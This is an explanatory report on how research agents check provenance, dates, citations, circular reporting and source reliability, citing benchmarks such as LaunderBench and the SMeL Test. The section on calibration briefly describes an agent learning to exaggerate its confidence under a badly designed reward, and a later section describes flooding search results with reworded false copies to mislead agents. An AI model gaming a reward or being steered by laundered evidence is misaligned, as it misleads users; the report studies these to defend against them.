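The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, has built signatures and timestamps into Content Credentials, a provenance format for images and other media. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares them to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file. They can record which camera or program made an image, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved.

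Valid credentials are evidence of who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that they don't prove the content is true. Anyone can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture, so the agent has to run a validator, a program that checks the signed data.

Credentials can contradict the image they describe. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced images with valid credentials attributing them to a human and an invisible watermark that contradicted those credentials. The agent can catch this internal inconsistency only by running both checks and comparing the results.

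The system also has security flaws. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) replaced the timestamp of a signed image, and the validators didn't detect the change. They also changed the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The signature didn't cover the location because C2PA lets manufacturers leave some data unprotected so that users can remove it for privacy.

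Validators can also disagree. Someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon later revoked the camera's certificate. Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. The paper's dates are inconsistent. It places the revocation in November 2025 and the test "over six months later", but the paper is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November. The disagreement between the validators doesn't depend on either date, so an agent could still use that result.

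A failed check can also be a false alarm. One image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

Most images have no credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, checks images from websites around the world. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had credentials in July 2026, and four of those came from IPTC's own site. Thirteen of the 15 had valid credentials, one file had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired.

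Missing credentials are almost no evidence that an image is fake. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and C2PA acknowledges that its design can't prevent complete removal. Some devices never add them to ordinary photos. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added them only to photos edited with AI.

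Social networks also leave much AI-generated content unlabelled, so an agent shouldn't assume that an unlabelled image is a real photo. In October 2025 the news site Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them. In its second audit, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% each, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

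### Testing a claimed date

Conflicts between dates inside one text need no outside evidence, but a backdated document can be perfectly consistent. The agent then has to look for limits on when someone could have written it. Some evidence gives an earliest possible date, such as an event that the text mentions. Other evidence, such as an archived copy, gives a latest possible date. If the earliest dates are $l_1, \dots, l_m$ and the latest dates are $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the true date $t$ satisfies

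$$\max(l_1, \dots, l_m) \le t \le \min(u_1, \dots, u_n).$$

A claimed date outside this range is wrong, provided the evidence is sound. A date inside the range is only possible.

The file name of IPTC's *C2PA FAQs*, for example, includes the date 8 July 2027, but the file was already online in 2026. The text also mentions a list that the European Commission is expected to finish "in late 2026". The year in the file name is therefore wrong. It was probably meant to be 2026, and nothing about the error suggests fraud.

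The usual sources of evidence all have weaknesses:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Web archive capture | The page existed by the capture date | The first capture may come years after publication, and an archived page may load images from another date |
| File metadata | When software recorded creating or saving the file | Exporting a file can reset the date, a computer's clock may be wrong, and anyone can edit the metadata |
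| Domain registration | When the current registration of the web address began | The site may have moved from an older address, or a forger may have bought an old one |
| Publication registry or preprint server | When the registry or server recorded the work | Publishers sometimes register old articles years later, and authors may have revised the text since |

When the agent checks a source against an archive capture, it should compare the text as well as the address, since a page that existed in 2021 may have had completely different content then. The lack of a capture means little, because archives miss many pages and some site owners ask them not to keep copies.

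Suppose a report is dated 12 March 2021, but its website's domain was registered on 2 June 2023, the PDF's creation date is 5 June 2023 and the first archive capture is from 9 June 2023. Someone may have written the report in 2023 and backdated it, or a small organization may have moved to a new website and exported its old reports again. Both would leave the same traces, so the agent can report only that it found no trace of the report before June 2023. To go further, it could look for the organization's old website, or for something in the text that the author couldn't have known in March 2021.

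Registry records are often the strongest evidence of a source's date of origin, because the author usually can't change them. For example, the preprint server's record is better evidence of when the first bixonimania preprint was posted than the date given in a later article.

### Checking references

An agent checking a reference should find out whether the identifier leads to a record, whether that record matches the citation, and whether the cited work supports the claim. Many publications have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to a record of the title, authors and date. The agent should look up the DOI and compare those details with the reference.

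A failed lookup doesn't show that a work doesn't exist. İlter (2026) corrects such a mistake in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. The paper's first version, from January 2026, reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research couldn't be traced. But the software had read the references from PDFs and often added stray text to valid DOIs. In November, İlter repeated the audit with the surveys' source files and never counted a failed lookup as evidence that a work didn't exist. Only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) turned out to be fabricated, and the first version had flagged none of them.

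Most of the 13 references mixed details from real papers with invented ones. Two had the correct identifier for the paper they misdescribed. In one of these, the identifier led to a real paper called Self-Refine, but the reference gave invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. An agent that checked only whether the identifier worked would have accepted the reference.

The same audit found more innocent errors than fabrications. It found 41 real works with a wrong or broken identifier, so an agent that encounters such an identifier should search for the title and authors before suspecting fabrication.

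Fabricated references are still rare, but they are increasing quickly. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes an audit in *The Lancet* that found at least one fabricated reference in about one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. It also describes a study that estimated the share of all references that were fabricated in 2025, which ranged from 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, a server popular in the social sciences. These estimates are based on the rise in untraceable titles since language models came into wide use, so they can't show who or what invented a particular reference.

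Peer review hasn't stopped nonexistent references from becoming more common. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers containing them at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), apparently summarizing the same audit, reports that the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. It calls this a more than tenfold increase, but 2.59 divided by 0.28 is about 9.3, and rounding can't explain the difference.

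Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found a similar trend in computing education research. Fabricated references at the SIGCSE conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Across all the publications they examined, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated.

Automatic reference checkers flag many sound references. Badalova and Mayr tried five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. The most conservative, HalluCiteChecker, caught 18 and wrongly flagged 20. If three in every 1,000 references were fabricated and RefChecker's error rates stayed the same, fewer than one in a hundred of the references it flagged would be fabricated. An agent can use these programs to decide which references to examine, but it needs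 to look up each flagged reference before reporting a problem.

An agent can also introduce errors by retyping a reference. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions. With ordinary web search, 28.2% of the references were completely correct. With access to DBLP, a database of computer science publications, 47.1% were correct when the model wrote out the references and 82.7% when software copied them from the database. When using web search, the model sometimes changed unfamiliar names into more common ones, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". An agent that did this while checking a document could report a mismatch that it had created, so code should fetch the record and compare it with the reference.

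Checking whether a cited work supports a claim takes longer, because the agent has to open the work and find the relevant passage. The passage should concern the same people, quantity and period as the claim, and express the same degree of certainty. If the agent can read only the abstract and doesn't find the claim there, the claim is unverified, since it may appear in the full text. Valla had the whole text of the Acts of Sylvester, so he could reject the claim that the Donation came from it.

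A reference can pass all three checks and still mislead, as the Cureus article's citation of the bixonimania preprint did. Circular references can also pass, because each cited page exists and contains the claim.

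## Tracing repeated claims to their origin

When several pages repeat a claim, a research agent should count its independent origins rather than the pages. Ten pages that all rely on one anonymous guess are no better evidence than the guess. The agent can often find the origins by following citations backwards, and shared mistakes can reveal pages that copied without citation. A circular citation is an internal inconsistency, but the main experiment discussed here, *LaunderBench*, tests weakly supported claims on pages that do not contradict themselves.

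### A claim that became its own source

In 2014 an anonymous editor added a sentence to the Wikipedia article on the British comedian Dave Gorman, claiming that he had paused his career for a sponsored hitchhike through the Pacific Rim. When someone questioned the sentence, an article in The Northern Echo, a regional English newspaper, was cited as evidence. But the newspaper had published that article in September 2014, after the sentence appeared on Wikipedia. Gorman denied the story on his television show two years later.

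This pattern is called citogenesis, a word from a 2011 comic by Randall Munroe. It is hard to spot because an agent that followed Wikipedia's reference would have found a real newspaper article containing the claim. But the claim was on Wikipedia before the article was published, so the article can't have been the editor's source. To find out when the claim was added, the agent has to open the page's revision history, because the current version doesn't show whether the claim or the reference came first.

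A respected outlet can also make an error very hard to remove by repeating it. In 2009 someone added the wrong release year for the Casio F-91W watch to Wikipedia, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Primary sources confirmed the right year several times, but the wrong one remained until a Las Vegas television station reported on the mistake in 2019.

### Following citations to their end

Suppose an agent finds five pages stating that a bridge, invented for this example, opened in 1874.

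| Page | When the claim appeared there | Source given for it |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | March 2016 | Newspaper feature (reference added in 2019) |
| Newspaper feature | June 2018 | Encyclopedia article |
| Travel guide | 2020 | Newspaper feature |
| Tourist office website | 2021 | None |
| Engineers' survey | 2022 | Toll records in the county archive |

The agent can trace the claim in five steps:

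1. Draw a graph with an arrow from each page to every source it gives for this claim. References for other claims don't count.
2. Order the pages by the date on which the claim first appeared on each. An arrow from an older claim to a newer source, like the one from the encyclopedia to the newspaper, suggests a circular citation.
3. Follow the arrows until they reach something that cites nothing further. The survey leads to the toll records, and the tourist office website leads nowhere.
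4. Collapse each loop into a single point. The encyclopedia and the newspaper cite each other, so they count once. Without this step, an agent looking for pages that cite nothing would miss the loop altogether.
5. Count the end points, and check whether each one could have established the fact.

This example has three end points: the loop, the tourist office website and the toll records. The loop began with an edit that had no source, and the tourist office may have copied its date from another page. Only the toll records were made at the time of the opening. The agent therefore has one good source, and its report should cite those records instead of mentioning that five pages agree.

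The last step needs a rule for deciding whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes one in its instructions for grading an agent's citations. Two pages share an origin if one reposts or paraphrases the other, or if both republish the same press release. They are independent if their writers gathered evidence separately, for example by interviewing different witnesses to the same event. A summary that refers to reports by multiple outlets does not count as another origin.

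Dates can mislead the agent too. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions the "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as an example of false information online. An old article about the airline's 2002 bankruptcy had resurfaced in 2008 without its original date. An agent that dated the article by its reappearance would have treated a copy as the original source.

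### What copies do to the probability

Bayes' rule shows how much the number of origins matters. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before the agent reads anything, and a source is three times as likely to state it if it is true as if it is false. With $k$ independent sources, the odds that the claim is true are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 3^k.$$

Three independent sources give odds of 6.75 to 1, or a probability of about 0.87. If two of the three copied the other, $k$ is 1, the odds are 0.75 to 1, and the probability is about 0.43. The claim is then more likely false than true, but an agent that counted each page as an independent source would still give it a probability of about 0.87. With ten copies, the same agent's confidence would exceed 99.99%.

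Some pages are partly independent, for instance because the author copied a claim but also made a phone call to check it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes an approximation by Wu (2026) for such cases, in which $m$ sources with the same upstream origin count as

$$\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ ranges from 0 for full independence to 1 for pure copying. If $\rho$ is 0.5, three sources count as 1.5, and the probability in the example is about 0.57. Further pages add less and less. Even a thousand of them would count as slightly under two sources, for a probability of about 0.69. An agent will rarely know $\rho$ with any precision, but the formula is a good reason to be unimpressed by a long list of similar pages.

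The quality of the origins matters as well as their number. Someone guessing on a forum might be only 1.2 times as likely to name a date if it is right as if it is wrong. Their guess would raise the probability that the date is right from 20% to 23%, however many pages repeat it.

### Pages that copy without citing

Many pages, like the tourist office website, give no source. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to detect copying between sources by looking at the facts they share. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful, independent sources will often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake.

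Suppose two sources give the same true value for $k_t$ facts, the same false value for $k_f$ facts and different values for $k_d$ facts. With the settings that Dong and colleagues used for their main test on real data, the odds that one of the two copied from the other are approximately

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 1.2^{k_t} \times 400^{k_f} \times 0.2^{k_d}.$$

Under these settings, 20% of pairs of sources involve copying, an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, each fact has 100 possible false values, and a copier copies 80% of its values. If two sources agree on ten true values and nothing else, the probability of copying is about 61%. If one of the ten shared values is false, the probability is 99.8%.

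Detecting copying requires knowing which values are false, but a vote on that is unreliable until the copies have been discounted. To solve this, Dong and colleagues' program estimates who copied, takes a vote that discounts the copies, and uses the result to revise its estimates of who copied. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

The paper's example uses five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied a third, with a few changes, so a simple majority vote is wrong about three of the researchers. At first the program also put the probability of copying between the two most accurate sources at 87%, because they agreed on three employers. That probability fell to 18% once the program had identified the shared answers as true. The program then got four researchers right, and all five when it also gave more weight to accurate sources.

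The method also worked on real data from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote particular computer science books. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote gave the right authors for 71% of them. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, taking each store's accuracy into account raised it to 87%, and treating similar author lists as partial agreement raised it to 89%. The ten stores that others copied most were not especially reliable as a group, since a majority vote among them was right only 58% of the time.

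A research agent with five pages about a bridge has much less to compare, but it can still look for shared mistakes in other details. If the tourist office and the newspaper misspell the engineer's name in the same unusual way, they probably took the date from the same source. Langlois and Seignobos drew a similar conclusion from accounts that give identical details in the same order. Unusual mistakes are the best evidence, because more than one author can easily pick up a popular misconception independently.

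Shared mistakes may also survive rewording, since a language model can rewrite every sentence on a page and still leave a misspelled name or wrong date in place. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Lee and Kim, 2026) found that passages with varied wording can create false corroboration and still get past near-duplicate filters.

The method doesn't directly show which source copied the other. Dates help, and so does comparing accuracy. If the facts a source shares with another are much more or much less accurate than the rest of its facts, it is probably the copier.

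Careful deception can defeat the method. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 crude copies could not make the method accept a false value. But six false sources were enough when they copied only half of their other values from one another and chose the rest at random. Four were enough when the source they copied was right about everything else, so a forger who surrounds one lie with accurate information is hard to catch this way.

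### Testing models on claims with one weak origin

Jiao and colleagues tested whether models notice that many pages depend on one weak origin when the citations are visible. Each of the 100 weak-origin scenarios in *LaunderBench* has five pages about an invented fact. The origin is an anonymous forum guess, a hunch on a personal blog, an unsourced wiki edit, a content-farm article or a piece of satire. Ninety-six of the scenarios have a matched control in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim.

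Twelve models answered a question about each claim and described how well established the answer was. A language model then judged whether each answer presented the claim as established, and stronger judges agreed with about 98% of its decisions.

The weak origins often sound weak, so a model could pass this test without looking at the citations. Jiao and colleagues ran a second test with 100 pairs of bundles in which every page has the same neutral style, like an entry in a register. The bundles in each pair differ only in two citation links, which determine whether the pages all depend on one origin or on two. For both tests, the table shows how often each model presented the claim as established.

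| Model | Weak origin (%) | Matched control (%) | Links only: one origin (%) | Links only: two origins (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
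| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

The models with the highest failure rates in the first test are mostly old or cheap, but developers still use cheap models as sub-agents. Among the six worst models, 79% of the answers that presented a weak claim as established explicitly cited agreement between sources. These models had access to the citations but still relied on the number of pages that repeated the claim.

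The models could follow a clear warning, however. In a third version of the scenarios, the page that cited the origin had an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source. No model then presented more than 4% of the claims as established.

Weak origins were hardest to detect behind long chains of citations. GPT-4.1 failed on 33 of 34 scenarios in which the pages formed a chain, but on only 7 of 33 in which they all cited the origin directly. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the arrangement of citations may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent that follows citations only one step back will miss many weak origins.

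Failure rates depend heavily on which model wrote the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini failed 96% of the time on the main set, written by Claude Opus, but 37% on a smaller set by o3 and 47% on another by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and the Claude models had no failures on either smaller set, so the gap between strong and weak models is more reliable than any single failure rate.

Haiku and Sonnet, two of the strong models, almost never failed the first test. In the links-only test, which used neutral pages, they presented 68% and 53% of the single-origin claims as established, nearly as many as when there were two origins. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively when the links changed. One neutral register entry may be enough support for a claim, so the difference between the last two columns matters more than either number. A model that accepts nearly every claim in both may simply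 have a low standard of proof.

Jiao and colleagues then rewrote the origin pages so that their writers admitted to guessing. No model presented more than 4% of the claims as established, whichever way the links ran. Haiku and Sonnet had apparently been reacting to the wording of the weak origins. This is worrying because a baseless claim in a document that merely looks official, such as one written in the style of a public register, contains no such hint.

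### Real incidents and unopened origins

Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 documented cases of circular reporting and copying, including Gorman's hitchhike and the Casio watch. When given only pages that repeated the claim, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established, and Claude Opus presented one. Adding a page that explained the claim's origin reduced these numbers to one and zero.

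For ten of the incidents, they instead added the archived Wikipedia version in which the unsourced claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented seven of the claims as established, treating the old version as another source supporting the claim. An agent must therefore recognize the origin as well as find it. Opus presented none as established, but its results on real incidents are hard to interpret because in at least three cases it had already learned that the story was debunked.

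Agents may never open the origin. Jiao and colleagues ran GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, with a simulated search engine. In every run, the text the agent collected included a reference to the weak origin, but the agent never retrieved the origin itself, even in the half of runs where it was available. The agent presented the claim as established in all 60 runs with GPT-4o-mini and in four runs with Haiku.

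In a small pilot, GPT-4o-mini presented 2 of 30 claims as established when the pages it saw included the origin with its caveat. It presented 23 as established when it saw only confident repetitions. This suggests that a missing origin can matter a lot, so an agent that knows a page's source should open that source before relying on the page.

### From a citation graph to a verdict

Tracing the citations with a program and giving the model the resulting graph worked badly for GPT-4o-mini, the worst performer. On 30 scenarios, it still presented 22 of the claims as established. That number fell to 6 with a list of the origins, to 4 with the model's own written diagnosis, and to zero with a stated verdict on what kind of support the claim had.

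The graph may help so little because the model still has to work out what it implies about the claim. A list of links can even cause new errors. In a separate task, models had to say whether each person in a chain had a report first-hand or through intermediaries. GPT-4o made no mistakes when it read the chain as prose, but it called 29 of 60 relayed reports first-hand when it read the same chain as a list of links.

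The agent should end a trace with a statement like "All five pages depend on one anonymous forum post, and no independent source confirms the date." It also helps to make clear to the agent that the number of good sources can be zero. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to count the independent primary sources in 30 weak-origin scenarios, it correctly answered zero in only three. In the others, it usually counted the anonymous origin, or one of the pages that repeated it, as an independent primary source.

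A verdict also solves the handoff problem from the first section, where GPT-4o's correct judgements disappeared from its summaries. Jiao and colleagues propose that one model read the pages and record its verdict in a fixed field, which the system then passes unchanged, with a short briefing, to the model that writes the answer. With Claude Opus as the reader, four cheaper OpenAI models wrote answers that presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 controls. With the small model gpt-5-mini as the reader, the result on the weak claims was just as good, at about an eighth of the cost.

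Giving the verdict as a data field or as a fixed English sentence produced identical results. When Opus wrote the warning in its own words, the other models still rejected every weak claim, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because the free text sometimes included unnecessary caveats. Copying is generally safer than rewriting in these systems. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examined a research system called AI-Q and found mistakes in 62.0% of sampled output from summaries of several documents, but in only 3.8% of extracted snippets.

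The weakness of this handoff is that it depends entirely on the first verdict. As the reader, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly reported independent support for 41 of the 100 weak claims. The writing models followed the verdicts without checking them, and presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers based on a wrong verdict and in none of the 236 based on a correct one.

Developers should therefore test the reader separately, on sound claims as well as weak ones. Mistral-7B labelled all 100 weak claims correctly, but only because it also called 95 of the 96 sound controls weak. Nine models labelled every weak claim and every control correctly. Even a perfect score is not enough to qualify a model, because Haiku, one of the nine, correctly identified and counted the single shared origin in only 17 of 100 cases in the links-only test.

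Real reports are harder to check than these tests in two ways. Each test verdict covers one claim, whereas a research report may contain dozens, each with its own sources. The *LaunderBench* pages also show exactly who cites whom, but on the web an agent has to reconstruct the citation graph from links, dates and similarities. Any of these may be missing or wrong, and errors in the graph limit how reliable the verdict can be.

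The original labels also had no option for the common case of a claim with one real source that other pages repeat. Jiao and colleagues have since added the number of independent sources to the record. For the bridge, that number would be one, and the agent could state the date and cite the toll records.

### Filtering out reworded copies

*Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) studies the same problem in deep research agents. As *EchoSpec* describes the paper, the agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. The paper proposes a filter that treats pages with the same underlying structure as one source, and the filter reduced the effect.

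Such a filter could help where citations are missing, because two pages may present the same points in the same order even if they share few words. But independent company filings often have the same structure because the law requires it, so a careless filter might merge them. The filter would also miss forged copies that each have a different structure because, as *EchoSpec* notes, it depends on a shared template.

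The filter also works only on pages the agent has already retrieved. *EchoSpec* tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions it could answer correctly when the collection contained no false copies. The model found the primary evidence 53% of the time with one false copy in the collection, but only 20% of the time with eight, because the copies filled the top search results and the agent stopped searching early. Merging the eight copies into one would correct the count, but the agent would still have to search again to find the page they had displaced, which *EchoSpec* tries to train it to do.

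## Deciding how much to trust a source

When a research agent finds a flaw in a source, how much it lowers its trust should depend on how much more common that flaw is in unreliable documents than in reliable ones. The agent should then judge each claim separately, because a flawed document can still contain correct claims. Current models can often identify the better sources but don't consistently act on that distinction. Most of the experiments described here use false claims, conflicting documents or altered trust labels, and only one uses a planted internal inconsistency.

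### How far one flaw should lower trust

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, trust in a document fell from 90% to about 53% after the agent found a flaw that occurs in 5% of reliable documents and 40% of unreliable ones. The result depends on the starting level of trust as well as the flaw. The table uses invented rates to show how much trust should remain after one flaw.

| Flaw | Reliable documents with it (%) | Unreliable documents with it (%) | Trust if 50% at first | Trust if 90% at first | Trust if 99% at first |
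|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typing error | 60 | 66 | 48% | 89% | 99% |
| Sample size differs between text and table | 5 | 40 | 11% | 53% | 93% |
| Author's university cannot be traced | 0.1 | 5 | 2% | 15% | 66% |

A typing error should hardly change trust in a source, however high or low that trust was to begin with, because careful authors make typing errors almost as often as careless ones. An untraceable university should lower trust a great deal, even in a document that seemed almost certain to be reliable. A rare flaw shouldn't change trust if it is equally common in reliable and unreliable documents, such as one in 1,000 of each.

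Passing a check should also raise trust a little. If the agent looks for a mismatched sample size and finds none, trust rises from 90% to about 93%. The gain is small because 60% of unreliable documents pass too. An agent that lowered its trust after every flaw but never raised it after a clean check would become too suspicious on average.

### Where the rates could come from

The most direct method is to count the flaws in two groups of documents whose reliability is already known, such as studies that other teams have replicated and studies that journals retracted for fabrication. Brown and Heathers's survey of impossible averages can't provide a rate for each group, because it covers psychology papers in general.

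Small samples give very uncertain answers. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in 2 of 40 reliable documents and 16 of 40 unreliable ones. The rates are again 5% and 40%, but the true rate among reliable documents could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 16.5%. Even if the 40% is exact, trust in a document after finding the flaw could be anywhere from 24% to 79%.

The agent also needs a starting level for each source. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate it by comparing sources with one another:

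1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each of a set of factual questions, add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the highest total.
3. Score each source by how often it gave the chosen answer, ignoring questions it didn't cover.
4. Give high-scoring sources more weight, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

Hwang and colleagues tried this on claims by two politicians and an account on X, using Google News for comparison. The method estimated that 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0% of the claims were true, while the rates according to fact-checks were 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which selects claims worth checking, so these rates don't describe everything the politicians say.

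Agreement among sources is a poor guide to credibility when most of them share an error. *CrEst* (2025) infers credibility from agreement and acknowledges that this can fail if most of the retrieved documents are unreliable. Copies of a single unreliable page can make up that majority. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) instead updates each source's reliability score from users' feedback on past answers, but users can correct only the errors they recognize.

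An agent can also use published ratings, though they cover some sources much better than others. *MEDIAREF* (2026) found that models write vague background checks on small local outlets, which may be trustworthy but have received little outside scrutiny. An agent should treat such an outlet as unknown rather than unreliable. People tend to overrate familiar kinds of source. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu et al., 2025) reports that human annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, including many that a specialist rating service considered unreliable.

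### Checking whether trust is calibrated

An agent's trust is calibrated if it matches how often sources turn out to be right. Of the documents that an agent rates 80% likely to be reliable, about 80% should prove reliable. A developer can check this by grouping past documents by rating and comparing each group's rating with the share that proved reliable.

The Brier score condenses the comparison into one number. If the agent gives a document probability $p$ of being reliable, and $y$ is 1 if it proves reliable and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is

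$$(p-y)^2.$$

A rating of 90% costs 0.01 if the document proves reliable and 0.81 if it doesn't. Suppose the true probability is $q$. The expected penalty is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, so the agent does best by giving its honest estimate. For the document with a 53% chance of being reliable, an honest rating has an expected penalty of about 0.25. A rating of 100% has one of 0.47.

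Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose a developer rewards the agent with $1-|p-y|$, which also falls as the rating moves away from the outcome. When the true chance is 53%, the average reward is about 0.50 for an honest rating and 0.53 for a rating of 100%, so an agent trained on this reward would learn to exaggerate.

Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 90% of documents are reliable, an agent that rates every document at 90% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell reliable documents from unreliable ones. Its average Brier penalty is 0.090. An agent that also checks for a mismatched sample size, lowering its rating to 53% when it finds one and raising it to 93% when it doesn't, reduces the penalty to 0.077.

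### Trust in the claim

A document's reliability is only part of what the agent needs to know about a claim. Let $R$ be the probability that the document is reliable, $a$ the share of such claims that are true in reliable documents, and $b$ the share that are true in unreliable ones. The probability that the claim is true is

$$Ra + (1-R)b.$$

Suppose $a$ is 95%, and $b$ is 50% because even bad documents contain many true statements. When the flaw lowers $R$ from 90% to 53%, the probability of the claim falls only from about 91% to 74%. The agent should trust the claim less than this if the flaw affects it directly.

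A sound document can also be wrong about subjects outside its publisher's expertise. A hospital's annual report is good evidence of how many patients the hospital treated, but weak evidence of when the town was founded. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, give the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible about drugs than about films. They note that ratings for each source on each subject aren't available on a large scale. An agent with only one rating per website therefore has to consider whether the publisher would have had a way to know that particular fact.

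### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tests whether models prefer reliable sources and ignore unreliable ones. The benchmark, whose full name is the Synthetic Media Literacy Test, uses documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. GPT-4o wrote these in styles ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to Reddit, a fan fiction site and anonymous conspiracy texts. Each model saw the relevant documents among unrelated web pages and was told to discard untrustworthy sources.

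The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should abstain. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different answers, and the model should give the answer from the reliable document. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything that appears only in the unreliable document. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document was from Britannica.

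| Model | Failed to abstain (%) | Failed to give Britannica's answer (%) | Used the fan fiction in a summary (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |

When the encyclopedia and the fan fiction directly conflicted, OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia, so it could evidently tell the sources apart. But it repeated the fan fiction when no other source answered the question, and used it in almost half of its summaries. This is a serious weakness in a research agent, because many of the specific claims it finds will appear in only one source.

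All the models could correctly identify the better sources when asked. In one summary task, Gemini's reasoning included a note that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme mentioned only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common pattern, in which a model's own warnings gradually stop influencing its output.

A version with real news articles shows why scoring should separate abstentions from wrong answers. Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted conflicting trivial facts, such as the colour of a politician's shirt, into pairs of articles from Reuters and unreliable sites. Gemini failed to give the Reuters answer 24% of the time, but it said "I don't know" in 22% of cases and gave a wrong answer in only about 2%. Abstaining may be too cautious, but it is much less harmful than adopting the unreliable site's claim.

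### Later tests of source reliability

The models tested in SMeL are now old, and the later tests use different methods, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, attributed a number to one of 132 news sites, and asked again. When a more reliable and a less reliable site made the same claim, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one only 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

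Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate each source before answering. These ratings correlated with expert ratings at 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. The changes in the models' answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. The models therefore misjudged sources to some extent and made limited use of their own ratings.

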